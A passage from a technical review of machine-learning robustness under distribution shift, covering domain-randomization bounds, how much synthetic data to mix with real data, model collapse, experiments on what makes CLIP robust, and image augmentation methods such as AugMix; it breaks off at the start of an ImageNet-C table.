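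These results need several assumptions. The real environment must be one of the simulated ones. Training must find the best policy for the average over simulators, which is an idealisation. The policy must also have a memory, because it performs well by using its first steps to identify the environment. Finally, every state must be reachable from every other in a bounded expected time. Chen and colleagues call this last assumption natural. It may be for a robot arm, but a van that has hit someone can't return to the state before the collision. They also construct a case where the assumption fails and the gap grows in proportion to *H*, which is the worst possible growth.

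When settings vary continuously, the chance of drawing the real one exactly is zero, so the theorem uses a neighbourhood of simulators within distance ε of reality:

$$\mathrm{Gap}=O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e H\log(H\mathcal N)}}{\nu(\text{within }\varepsilon\text{ of reality})}+L\varepsilon\right).$$

Here *D* is the bound on travel time between states, $d_e$ and $\mathcal N$ measure the complexity of the simulator family, and *L* is the rate at which performance changes with distance. The denominator gives a reason not to randomise every setting as widely as possible. If the simulator has ten independent settings and a developer doubles the range of each, the probability of drawing settings close to reality falls by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. But if the ranges are too narrow, reality lies outside them and the theorem doesn't apply.

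Real measurements can help choose the ranges. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) fits ν to recorded data by maximum likelihood, choosing the distribution that makes the recordings most probable. It proves that with enough data the fitted distribution approaches the true setting. But the proof too assumes that the simulator family contains reality, that every recorded event is possible under every candidate distribution and that no other distribution explains the data equally well. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard test case in control theory. It shows that a well-chosen ν achieves the best possible rate of improvement as data accumulate. With little data, robust control, which prepares for the worst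 plausible case, does better.

No simulator contains reality exactly, so a bound that allows for mismatch is more useful. One such bound is due to As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, who study safety costs such as collisions:

$$C_{real}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\,C_\xi(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_W\big].$$

The real cost of policy π is at most its average simulated cost plus a multiple of $D_W$, the distance between the simulated and real distributions of what happens next. $D_W$ is multiplied by $L_C$, the sensitivity of future cost to the current state, and by γ/(1−γ), where γ, slightly below 1, discounts later costs. At γ = 0.99 this second factor is 99, so even a small mismatch can allow a real cost much higher than the simulated one.

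Averaging can hide danger even when the simulators are accurate. Suppose the firm trains a braking policy on ten simulated road surfaces and allows an average of one collision per 1,000 trips. A policy meets this limit if it has no collisions on nine surfaces and ten per 1,000 trips on the tenth, but if the real road is like the tenth, its collision rate will be ten times the limit. *SPiDR* addresses this by adding a penalty wherever the randomised simulators differ in their predictions of what happens next. This needs no real data, but differences between simulators are only a proxy for the mismatch between simulation and reality. If every simulator omits the spray behind lorries, the omission causes no difference in their predictions and adds no penalty.

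*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) cites AdaptSim, an earlier method that tunes the simulator for performance on the task. AdaptSim's developers argue that when no simulator setting can match reality, this may work better than copying the real dynamics as closely as possible.

### The best share of synthetic data

How much synthetic data to use depends on how biased they are and how many real data there are. The simplest case is estimating a mean μ. The developer has *n* real samples with variance 1, and their average has no bias and a variance of 1/*n*. Synthetic samples are unlimited, so their average has no variance, but it is off by a fixed bias *b*. If the synthetic average gets weight *w* and the real average gets 1−*w*, the expected squared error is

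$$E(w)=\frac{(1-w)^2}{n}+w^2b^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w^*=\frac{1/n}{1/n+b^2},\qquad E(w^*)=\frac{1}{n+1/b^2}.$$

For *b* = 0.1, using the synthetic data alone gives a squared error of 0.01 for every *n*. The other results are as follows.

| Real samples | Best weight on synthetic data | Squared error, real data only | Squared error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.0080 |
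| 100 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.0010 | 0.00091 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.000099 |

The formula for $E(w^*)$ implies that, at the best weight, the unlimited synthetic data are worth $1/b^2$ additional real samples, which here is 100. That is a fivefold improvement with 25 real samples and a 1% improvement with 10,000. If the bias doubles to 0.2, the synthetic data are worth only 25.

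Giving synthetic data too much weight can greatly increase error. If a developer with 10,000 real samples keeps the synthetic weight of 0.8 that suited 25 real samples, the squared error is 0.0064, which is 64 times the error from using the real data alone. Choosing the weight requires a rough estimate of *b*, and measuring *b* takes real data.

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, reach a similar conclusion for general learning problems. They minimise a loss that gives weight λ to synthetic data and 1−λ to real data, and prove an upper bound on the resulting error. One term of the bound grows with λ, in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic distributions (roughly, how far probability must be moved to turn one into the other). Another term measures how strongly the result depends on individual real examples, and tends to shrink as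 λ grows. The sum is U-shaped in λ, except when the distance is zero, in which case the best λ is 1.

They also derive a formula for the best ratio of synthetic to real examples in kernel regression, a classical method of fitting smooth functions. This ratio falls as real data accumulate, but far more slowly than when estimating a mean. Going from 25 to 10,000 real samples cuts the ratio of the two weights in the table above by a factor of 400, but cuts the kernel regression ratio by a factor of only about four at a typical smoothness setting. Both formulas give lower ratios as the generator gets worse. However, the kernel formula minimises an upper bound on the error, and the ratio that minimises the bound may not minimise the error itself.

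Their main test was to outline lesions in brain scans of patients with multiple sclerosis, using a real training set of 100 scans, or about 4,500 image slices. The synthetic slices came from a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. As the ratio of synthetic to real slices rose from 0.25 to 8, the validation loss first fell and then rose, whereas adding real scans kept lowering it. Shidani and colleagues then deliberately worsened the generator by stopping it before it had removed all the noise. The U-shaped curve became sharper and the best ratio fell, as the theory predicts. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs, a good generator improved accuracy, while worse ones brought diminishing gains or lowered accuracy. The description of that test seems inconsistent, because it reports more than 55,000 separate images drawn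 from a training set of 50,000.

The direction of these results is more convincing than the numbers. The formula gave a best ratio of 1.958 on raw pixel values, close to the observed 2, but it gave 0.12 after the pixels were rescaled to unit variance. Rescaling doesn't change what is in a picture, so the agreement with 2 is not strong evidence for the formula. Shidani and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation. Their rule of thumb is one to two synthetic examples for each real one. Researchers in vision and robotics mostly choose the ratio by training at several and comparing the results.

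All this assumes that the real data come from the right distribution. Under distribution shift, they may be biased too. If the real samples are off by 0.2 and the synthetic ones by 0.1 in the same direction, the best share of synthetic data is 1 for any *n*, because more real data only make the estimate of the wrong mean more precise. Shidani and colleagues add a term for this bias to their bound. They tested it with real scans from one imaging company, a target set from another, and a generator trained on the target company's scans. Synthetic scans helped considerably when the generator was good, but more scans from the first company were more useful when it was poor. For the van, this suggests that a decent simulation of night streets may help more than another thousand hours of recordings from summer afternoons.

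### Can a generator add information?

A common objection to synthetic data is that a generator fitted to a data set contains no facts about the world that the data set lacked. In information theory this follows from the data-processing inequality. Let *W* be some unknown fact about the world, *D* the recorded data and *S* the output of a generator that has no source besides *D* and random numbers. Then

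$$I(W;\,D,S)=I(W;\,D),$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Anyone who already has *D* learns nothing more about *W* from *S*.

If ten flips of a coin give seven heads, the estimated chance of heads is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.14. A program fitted to those flips can generate a million more, and an analyst who mistakes them for real ones will report 0.7 with a standard error of 0.0005, even though the coin may be fair. Likewise, a generator built only from the van's summer recordings can't show how snow looks through the van's camera.

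The inequality is correct, but it only covers generators with no outside source of information, and most useful generators have one. A simulator contains physics that the firm never recorded, such as how light scatters in fog. Its labels are exact because the program placed every object, including a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car. It can also render a thousand examples of a rare combination without waiting for them to appear in random recordings.

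A pretrained generator adds information from the data it was trained on. In the brain-scan test, Shidani and colleagues gave the lesion model 100 scans and trained the generator on the target company's remaining scans. The full collection held more than 200,000 scans across both companies. The synthetic slices therefore carried information from real patients whom the lesion model had never seen, and the result does not show that a hospital with only 100 scans would benefit from training a generator on them.

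Augmentation also relies on outside knowledge, because the developer has to know that a mirrored pedestrian is still a pedestrian. Learning algorithms don't extract everything their data contain. Even when generated examples add no new information, they can therefore help a model use more of its existing data, much as regularisation does.

The assumptions that augmentation and synthetic data bring into training can still be wrong. If a simulator models fog incorrectly, the error biases the training data, and no amount of extra rendering will remove it.

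### Repeated training on generated data

The replies above all depend on a source outside the model. Without one, model collapse may occur when developers repeatedly train a new generator on samples from the previous one. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with the first formal account of model collapse and lists the three sources of error they identified: the finite number of samples, the limited range of distributions a model can represent, and imperfections in training.

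Finite sampling alone can cause the problem. Suppose 10,000 images include one of a wheelchair user, and a generator draws 10,000 new images at random, with replacement, from the old ones. The chance that it never draws that image is $(1-1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. If it misses the image, no later generation can bring it back. With ten such images, the chance of losing all of them in the first round is only about 0.005%. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, find that the time until a sequence of models forgets a word is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original text. They also find that when a bell curve is refitted to *n* samples in each round, its standard deviation shrinks to zero in roughly *n* rounds.

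Whether developers keep the old data makes a large difference. Take a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and refit only its mean. If each round replaces the data with *n* new samples, every refit adds an independent error with variance 1/*n*, and after *t* rounds the expected squared error is *t*/*n*. It grows without limit. If each round adds *n* samples to everything collected so far, the *k*-th batch moves the mean only 1/*k* as far, and the expected squared error is

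$$\frac1n\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{t^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6n}\approx\frac{1.64}{n}.$$

With *n* = 100 and 100 rounds, the error is 1 in the first case and 0.016 in the second, even though only 1% of the accumulated data are real by then. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports this kind of result for much larger models and concludes that collapse no longer occurs if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data. Avoiding collapse doesn't make the synthetic data useful. In the example, accumulation ends with up to 64% more squared error than the first 100 real samples alone, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes the same disadvantage more generally.

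*Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues, appears to contradict this. *Position*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), describes it as claiming that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic fraction shrinks towards zero. Estimating a mean shows how both claims can be right. With a fixed synthetic weight of 0.1 and a bias of 0.1, a squared error of 0.0001 remains however many real samples the developer adds. At a million real samples, that is 100 times the error from using the real data alone. The developer can avoid this floor by lowering the weight as *n* grows, as the formula for $w^*$ requires. Dohmatob and colleagues count a model as collapsed when it does worse than real data would have allowed, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask only whether the error grows for ever.

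Schaeffer and colleagues argue that much of the literature consists of misunderstandings like this one. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including any increase in average error, error that grows without limit, vanishing variance and the loss of rare examples. One group interpreted a graph in which an image generator's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off as collapse, while another interpreted the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. Later work has not settled on a definition. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by the probability that a single sequence of models ends up away from the truth, because developers run the process once and never see the average over many runs. *Context Collapse* (2026) uses two of the eight definitions, unlimited error and vanishing variance.

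Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic forms of collapse are unlikely for large language models, because the data already on the internet remains available after a model is trained. In a simple model they chose, the expected time to total collapse is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy (a measure of variety), which for the world's text would allow trillions of models before collapse became noticeable. This is much less reassuring for a firm with 10,000 images. They also expect real data from the tails of the distribution to disappear, at a speed they can't predict, and they know of no work that connects the other definitions of collapse to how data accumulate. So the reassuring results concern average error, while protection against distribution shift depends largely on rare cases. Keeping the original recordings leaves the wheelchair user in the training set, but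 each round of generated images makes that one picture a smaller part of it.

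## Experiments on the diversity of real image collections

Real recordings contain details that nobody thought to specify, so a more varied collection of them should give some protection even against changes that developers did not foresee. The most thorough tests of this idea concern CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures and presented in 2021. CLIP lost much less accuracy under distribution shift than earlier models, and researchers have debated how much of this improvement came from the variety of its data.

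Most of the earlier models learned from ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 labelled classes. CLIP instead learns from images paired with captions. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), another does the same for a text, and training makes the vectors of an image and its caption more similar than those of mismatched pairs. To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a lion", and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector.

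Most of the evidence comes from four test sets with ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection process as closely as possible. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the classes. ObjectNet shows real objects against random backgrounds and from unusual angles.

### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ordinary test pictures usually do better on shifted ones too, so a high score on sketches may only mean that a model is good at recognising things in general. Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes this effect. Researchers fit a curve β to the scores of many ImageNet-trained models, which predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on the ordinary one. The effective robustness of a model *f* is the amount by which it beats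 the prediction:

$$\mathrm{ER}(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{shift}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{ord}(f)\big).$$

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). If a typical ImageNet model and a CLIP model both score 75% on ImageNet, they score about 63% and 69% on ImageNet-V2, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 6 points.

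The curve is close to a straight line once each accuracy has gone through the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, derive the line for a simple task with two classes. In their model, accuracy on test set *j* approaches

$$\mathrm{acc}_j=\Phi\!\left(\cos(\theta_j,\theta)\,\rho_j\cdot\frac{\rho\sqrt{n/d}}{\xi}\right)$$

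as the number of input features *d* grows. Here θ is the direction that separates the two classes in the training data, and $\theta_j$ is the direction that separates them in the test set. The numbers ρ and $\rho_j$ measure the strength of the signal relative to the noise in each, *n* is the number of training examples, and ξ is the randomness that the training method adds. The fraction on the right is the same for every test set, so it cancels when one divides the probit of one accuracy by that of another. The slope of the line therefore depends on where the training data come from, but not on how many there are or on the training method.

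Suppose the slope is 0.5 and a model gets 84% of the ordinary test set right, which corresponds to a probit of 1. Its probit on the shifted set is then 0.5, or 69% accuracy. Four times as much data from the same source doubles both probits, raising the accuracies to 98% and 84%. The model is now much more accurate on the shifted set, but it is still on the same line, so it has gained no effective robustness. Effective robustness is useful for comparing kinds of data, but a developer who wants fewer mistakes in new conditions should also look at plain accuracy.

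### Fixed images, different supervision

CLIP differed from its predecessors in several ways, so Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution of the images, language supervision in training, text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards matching images with their captions. Earlier experiments had ruled out size, because models trained on random subsets of the same data stay on the same line when accuracy under distribution shift is plotted against accuracy on the original test set.

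To separate the effect of the images from that of the language, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both class labels and natural captions. Many ImageNet pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they traced the originals and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, contains 463,622 pictures, and the text mentions the class name for 94% of them. They then trained the same type of image network on these pictures either with captions, as in CLIP, or with ordinary class labels. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

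| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels, 30% of the pictures | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all pictures | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Class labels, 40% of the pictures | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Class labels, all pictures | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

A fair comparison requires models with similar ImageNet accuracy, so the caption model is compared with two label models that saw fewer pictures, one less accurate on ImageNet and one more accurate. Its accuracy is between theirs on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, slightly below both on sketches, and slightly above both on ObjectNet. Captions gave no consistent advantage, and neither kind of model came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to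 as much as 38.3%, but accuracy on the shifted test sets again rose only as much as the trend line predicts.

The reverse experiment kept a more robust image source and removed most of the language. It used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. CLIP shows effective robustness when trained on this set. Fang and colleagues took a network trained without captions to match differently transformed versions of the same picture, and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of pictures whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full captions. Both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under shift.

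The two remaining candidates also explained little of the robustness. Trying over a hundred variations of the text prompts produced no real gain, and contrastive training on ImageNet's images without text gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Language helped indirectly, because captions let developers use a varied collection without labelling it.

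The experiments support the claim about the distribution better than the claim about diversity, because the ImageNet and Flickr pictures they compare differ in many respects besides diversity. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) later found the same pattern in 16 CLIP image networks with training sets as large as LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web pictures. This makes the result more general but doesn't show which property of the data matters.

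### What happens when web sources are mixed

If variety itself protected against distribution shift, training on several sources combined should work better than training on any one of them. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with six collections of captioned images: YFCC (Flickr), LAION and Conceptual Captions (web pages), RedCaps (Reddit), Shutterstock (stock photographs) and WIT (Wikipedia). They trained CLIP models on 5 to 15 million examples from each.

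No source was best on every test set. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, and those trained on RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, models trained on LAION, Conceptual Captions or Shutterstock did much better than the others. On ImageNet-V2, which hardly differs from ImageNet in style, models from all six sources fell on the same line. Wikipedia's careful curation gave no general advantage.

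They then replaced half of the 15 million YFCC pictures with LAION pictures. The mixture's line lay between those of the two sources, so on each shift the mixture was less robust than the better source alone. Using all 30 million pictures gave practically the same line as the half-and-half mixture of 15 million, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models also gave nearly the same line. A developer can therefore estimate the effect of adding a source without retraining on all the data.

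In the simple two-class model, this happens because the mixture's separating direction is a weighted average of the two sources' directions. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the mixture's slope then lies between the two sources' slopes. They advise testing each source on several kinds of shift and drawing more data from the better ones, instead of sampling at random from everything available.

Mixing sources can still make sense when nobody knows which shift will come, because the best source for that shift can't be picked in advance. "Diluted" robustness means only that the mixture is less robust to a particular shift than the best single source for it. A mixture of Shutterstock and RedCaps would probably be second best on both sketches and ObjectNet, which may be preferable to being best on one and poor on the other. The delivery van firm, however, knows that it needs night driving. Adding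 a million daytime pictures from the web would make its collection more varied but might dilute the night images it needs.

### Were the unseen domains really unseen?

Researchers designed these test sets to be unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet. Images collected from the whole web include many sketches and paintings, so CLIP's robustness to them may come from training on similar images. Two experiments, by largely the same group, measured how much this exposure contributes.

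In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first measured the similarity between individual pictures by comparing their vectors in an existing CLIP model. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in LAION-400M, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model correctly classified 35% of the sketches without close counterparts, but up to 69% of those with duplicates.

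To test whether CLIP's success came from training on pictures similar to the test pictures, they added ImageNet's training set to a deduplicated LAION collection of 200 million pictures. For each test sketch, they then removed every picture that resembled it more closely than anything in ImageNet did. This removed 8.3 million pictures, about 4%. A new CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch instead of 50.2%. An ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy should score about 14%, so effective robustness fell only from roughly 36 points to 31. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Close resemblance to the test pictures helps, but it explains only a small part of the advantage.

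The later experiment removed a whole visual domain. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases, mainly by whether they had fine texture. They trained classifiers on most of these pictures to sort the entire collection, and set the threshold high enough that about 98% of the pictures accepted for a category belonged there. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Using the classifiers, they also found that at least 6.4% of the 2023 training set, more than 11 million pictures, were still renditions after all removals.

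They then trained CLIP models on sets of 57 million pictures that differed in their share of renditions. They cleaned the test sets as well, since several contained pictures from the wrong domain. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over these cleaned sets.

| Training set | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
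| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural images, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was less than half of what the random sample gave. The third row rules out a poor training set from the strict sorting as the cause, because most of the pictures in that row's training set come from the same sorted natural images. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so scale alone did not make up for the missing domain. The 2024 paper concludes that robustness on renditions falls to about the level of ImageNet-trained models.

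The two experiments differ less than their titles suggest. The 2023 experiment removed the pictures closest to a sketch of a dog but left sketches of cats, cars and houses in the training set. The model could still learn what sketches look like from these, and what dogs look like from photographs. The 2024 experiment removed every clearly recognisable sketch. In terms of combinatorial coverage, the earlier experiment removed some *pairs* of object and style, while the later one removed a *value* of the style factor altogether. For the van's firm, the same difference would be between having no night pictures of cyclists and having no night pictures at all.

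This explanation is plausible but not proven. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised it in 2023 as an open question, and the later results are consistent with it but don't separate it from other explanations. A direct test would be to remove all sketches of dogs from the training set, keep all other sketches, and check whether the model recognises a sketched dog. The two experiments' percentages are also hard to compare, because the training sets differed in size and the 2024 figures average over more test sets.

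The natural-only model was still as robust as models trained on the full web collection to shifts that stay within photography, such as ObjectNet's odd angles and backgrounds. Real photographs from many sources therefore seem to protect against some shifts without drawings. But nobody removed photographs with odd angles and backgrounds from the model's 57 million training images, so this robustness may also come from training on images similar to those in the test.

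Another criticism of effective robustness is that it treats ImageNet as the ordinary test, although web pictures are the ordinary case for CLIP. Crabbé and colleagues report that when Shi and colleagues (2023) added YFCC as a reference distribution alongside ImageNet, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. Part of CLIP's apparent robustness therefore depends on which distribution researchers use as the reference.

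### The case for captions

*Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) disputes the view that the text hardly matters. It compares CLIP-style training with plain classifiers whose labels came from searching the captions for class names. The plain classifiers were sometimes more robust on pictures from LAION and Conceptual Captions, but always less robust on YFCC. The loss function and the way of assigning labels can therefore change robustness even when the pictures come from the same source. The paper also warns that trends among weak models may not continue among strong ones. This caution applies to much of the work above, in which several models score below 40% on ImageNet.

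The choice of captions also affected which pictures remained. A CLIP-style model trained on about 2 million random YFCC examples averaged 5.4% accuracy on the shifted sets. With 2.2 million examples whose captions matched an improved list of class names, it averaged 10.8%, while ImageNet accuracy rose only from 11.9% to 16.7%. Much of this benefit probably comes from using the text to select relevant pictures, which again changes the training distribution. Feuer and colleagues also cite work by Santurkar and colleagues, in which caption training transferred to new tasks better than image-only training, provided that the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent.

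*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examines robustness to imbalance between classes, not to shifted test sets. More informative captions made a class's accuracy depend less on how often the class occurred in training. Comparing only the classes in the current batch, as CLIP does, also reduced this dependence. An ordinary classifier gained much of the same benefit when each training step included only a random selection of classes. This may be worth trying for a developer who has few pictures of wheelchair users.

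### Prior exposure as a benefit and as a problem for testing

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), a paper on language models, distinguishes three levels of contamination: training data may contain exact copies of test examples, examples with the same meaning, or only examples from the same distribution as the test. By the third standard, every developer who collects training data from the operating domain contaminates the test on purpose. For a product, this overlap is coverage, and the van's firm should welcome a network pretrained on a million images of snowy streets.

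It becomes a problem when the firm uses the result as evidence about other conditions. Suppose it keeps all its fog recordings out of training, uses them to test a detector built on a web-trained network, and finds that the detector works. The network had very likely been trained on web photographs of fog, so the test gives little reason to expect the detector to work with a condition that is also missing from the web, such as a new type of vehicle or an unusual fault in the van's own camera.

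The 2024 mixing experiments offer more practical help. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point and raised it on renditions by 23. Models that started with more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. If this carries over to driving, a modest number of real night recordings added to a large daytime collection could help considerably. The best ratio of renditions to natural images is less clear, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues put it between 1:3 and 1:1 in their text but between 1:1 and 3:1 in a figure caption. The two ranges overlap only at 1:1.

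Irrelevant variety seems to add little. In the 2023 work, training on 100 million pictures selected for their resemblance to six ImageNet test sets gave about the same accuracy as training on the full deduplicated collection of 200 million. However, selecting pictures this way requires knowing the target conditions, and the resulting small collection may be worse for other conditions.

Crabbé and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP networks on ImageNet reduced the effective robustness they had gained from pretraining, although a significant part remained for nearly all pretraining sets. A firm that fine-tunes a web-trained network on its own summer recordings should therefore test the network on other conditions before and after fine-tuning.

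### Newer encoders

Results for DINOv2, a more recent image encoder (a network that turns images into vectors), show a similar risk. DINOv2 learned from a large image collection without captions. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares it with other encoders inside agents that learn to act in simulated environments. In a table-top task, agents with pretrained encoders did worse than those with the standard encoder under modest shifts but better under hard ones. In simulated driving, a DINOv2 encoder left unchanged during training lost 6% of its performance under a weak shift and 33% under a strong one. Fully fine-tuned encoders held up under the weak shift but collapsed under the strong one. The comparison doesn't establish whether DINOv2 handles hard shifts because it learned general features or because its training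 images included similar conditions.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) treats the usual tests as compromised by web-scale training. As a substitute, it uses unlearning, which makes a trained model forget chosen data, to test CLIP on some domains as if it had never seen them. This takes much less compute than retraining without those domains, but traces of the forgotten data may remain. The paper also warns that forcing a pretrained model to ignore all differences between domains can destroy useful features.

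The influence of the training distribution is well established, but it remains uncertain how robust current encoders are beyond what they saw in training. Testing this with the 2024 paper's method would require removing a domain from the original training data and retraining the encoder. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, and Nguyen and colleagues note that one of the original CLIP models took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors. According to the 2024 paper, its findings should hold for larger collections because the loss was so stable up to 57 million pictures, but this extrapolates to training sets many times larger.

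## Experiments on augmentation

Researchers who augment a data set know exactly which variations they added, so they can test the model on variations they left out, which is rarely possible with data collected from the web. Most experiments on augmentation therefore measure whether training on some transformations prepares a model for others.

### The main kinds of augmentation

The simplest augmentations are photometric operations, such as lowering the contrast, and geometric ones, such as rotation. Hofmeijer and colleagues also describe masking, which blanks out part of an image, and RandAugment, which applies a few operations drawn at random from a fixed list.

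Other methods combine images. Mixup superimposes two of them, $\tilde x=\lambda x_A+(1-\lambda)x_B$, and mixes their labels in the same ratio, so a blend of 70% cat picture and 30% dog picture gets the label 70% cat and 30% dog. Mosaic arranges several images in a grid and takes a random crop. Objects then appear in unfamiliar surroundings, which weakens misleading correlations between objects and backgrounds.

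Style transfer keeps the content of one image but gives it the colours and textures of another, such as a painting. A common method, AdaIN, works on a network's internal features. Inside the network an image becomes a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers that responds to some visual pattern. AdaIN gives each channel *a* of the content image the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the matching channel *b* of the style image:

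$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(a,b)=\sigma(b)\,\frac{a-\mu(a)}{\sigma(a)}+\mu(b).$$

A second network turns the result back into a picture. MixStyle skips this step and blends the statistics of two training images inside the model during training, which takes less computing and avoids the flaws of a reconstructed picture. Blending adds little if all the images have similar statistics, as the van's summer recordings probably do. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a remedy by Fan and colleagues, who multiply each channel's mean and standard deviation by random factors centred on one.

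Frequency mixing uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which gives its position. The amplitudes mostly carry the image's style, and the phases carry its shapes. Frequency mixing blends the amplitudes of two images, keeps the phases of the first and transforms the result back into an image.

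DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through altered neural networks. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) used one network built for image compression and another built to increase resolution, and randomly zeroed, negated or transposed some of their weights and intermediate values. They then trained the classifier on the clean images and both distorted copies of each. Untrained networks with random weights worked about as well, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on what the two networks had learned about real images.

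### AugMix step by step

A long chain of operations can distort an image beyond recognition, while a single operation adds little variety. Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, address both problems by mixing several short chains:

1. The program draws three operations from its list, such as rotation, shifting or posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). It applies the first one, the first two or all three to the original image, choosing the length at random.
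2. It does this three times, always starting from the original, and superimposes the three results with random weights that add up to one.
3. It draws a number *m* between 0 and 1 and blends the original, with weight *m*, with the mixture, with weight 1−*m*.
4. It repeats the whole procedure to make a second version.

For example, with chain weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and *m* = 0.4, the final image is 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain.

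Training uses all three images. The loss is the usual one on the original plus a penalty when the model's answers differ between versions. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the class probabilities that the model gives for the original and the two versions, and *M* is their average, the penalty is proportional to the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$JS=\tfrac13\big(KL[p_0\Vert M]+KL[p_1\Vert M]+KL[p_2\Vert M]\big),$$

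where *KL* is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when the three answers agree. If a two-class model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.9 on one version and 0.3 on the other, it is about 0.19.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much each part of AugMix contributed on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10's small photographs. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 26.9%. A single random chain lowered it to 17.0%, and adding the penalty lowered it further to 14.7%. Mixing chains without the penalty gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Most of the gain came from random variety. Combining AugMix with mixup raised the error to 13.3%, so more mixing did not always help.

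### ImageNet-C

The standard test for such methods is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created it by applying 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity:

| Group | Corruptions |
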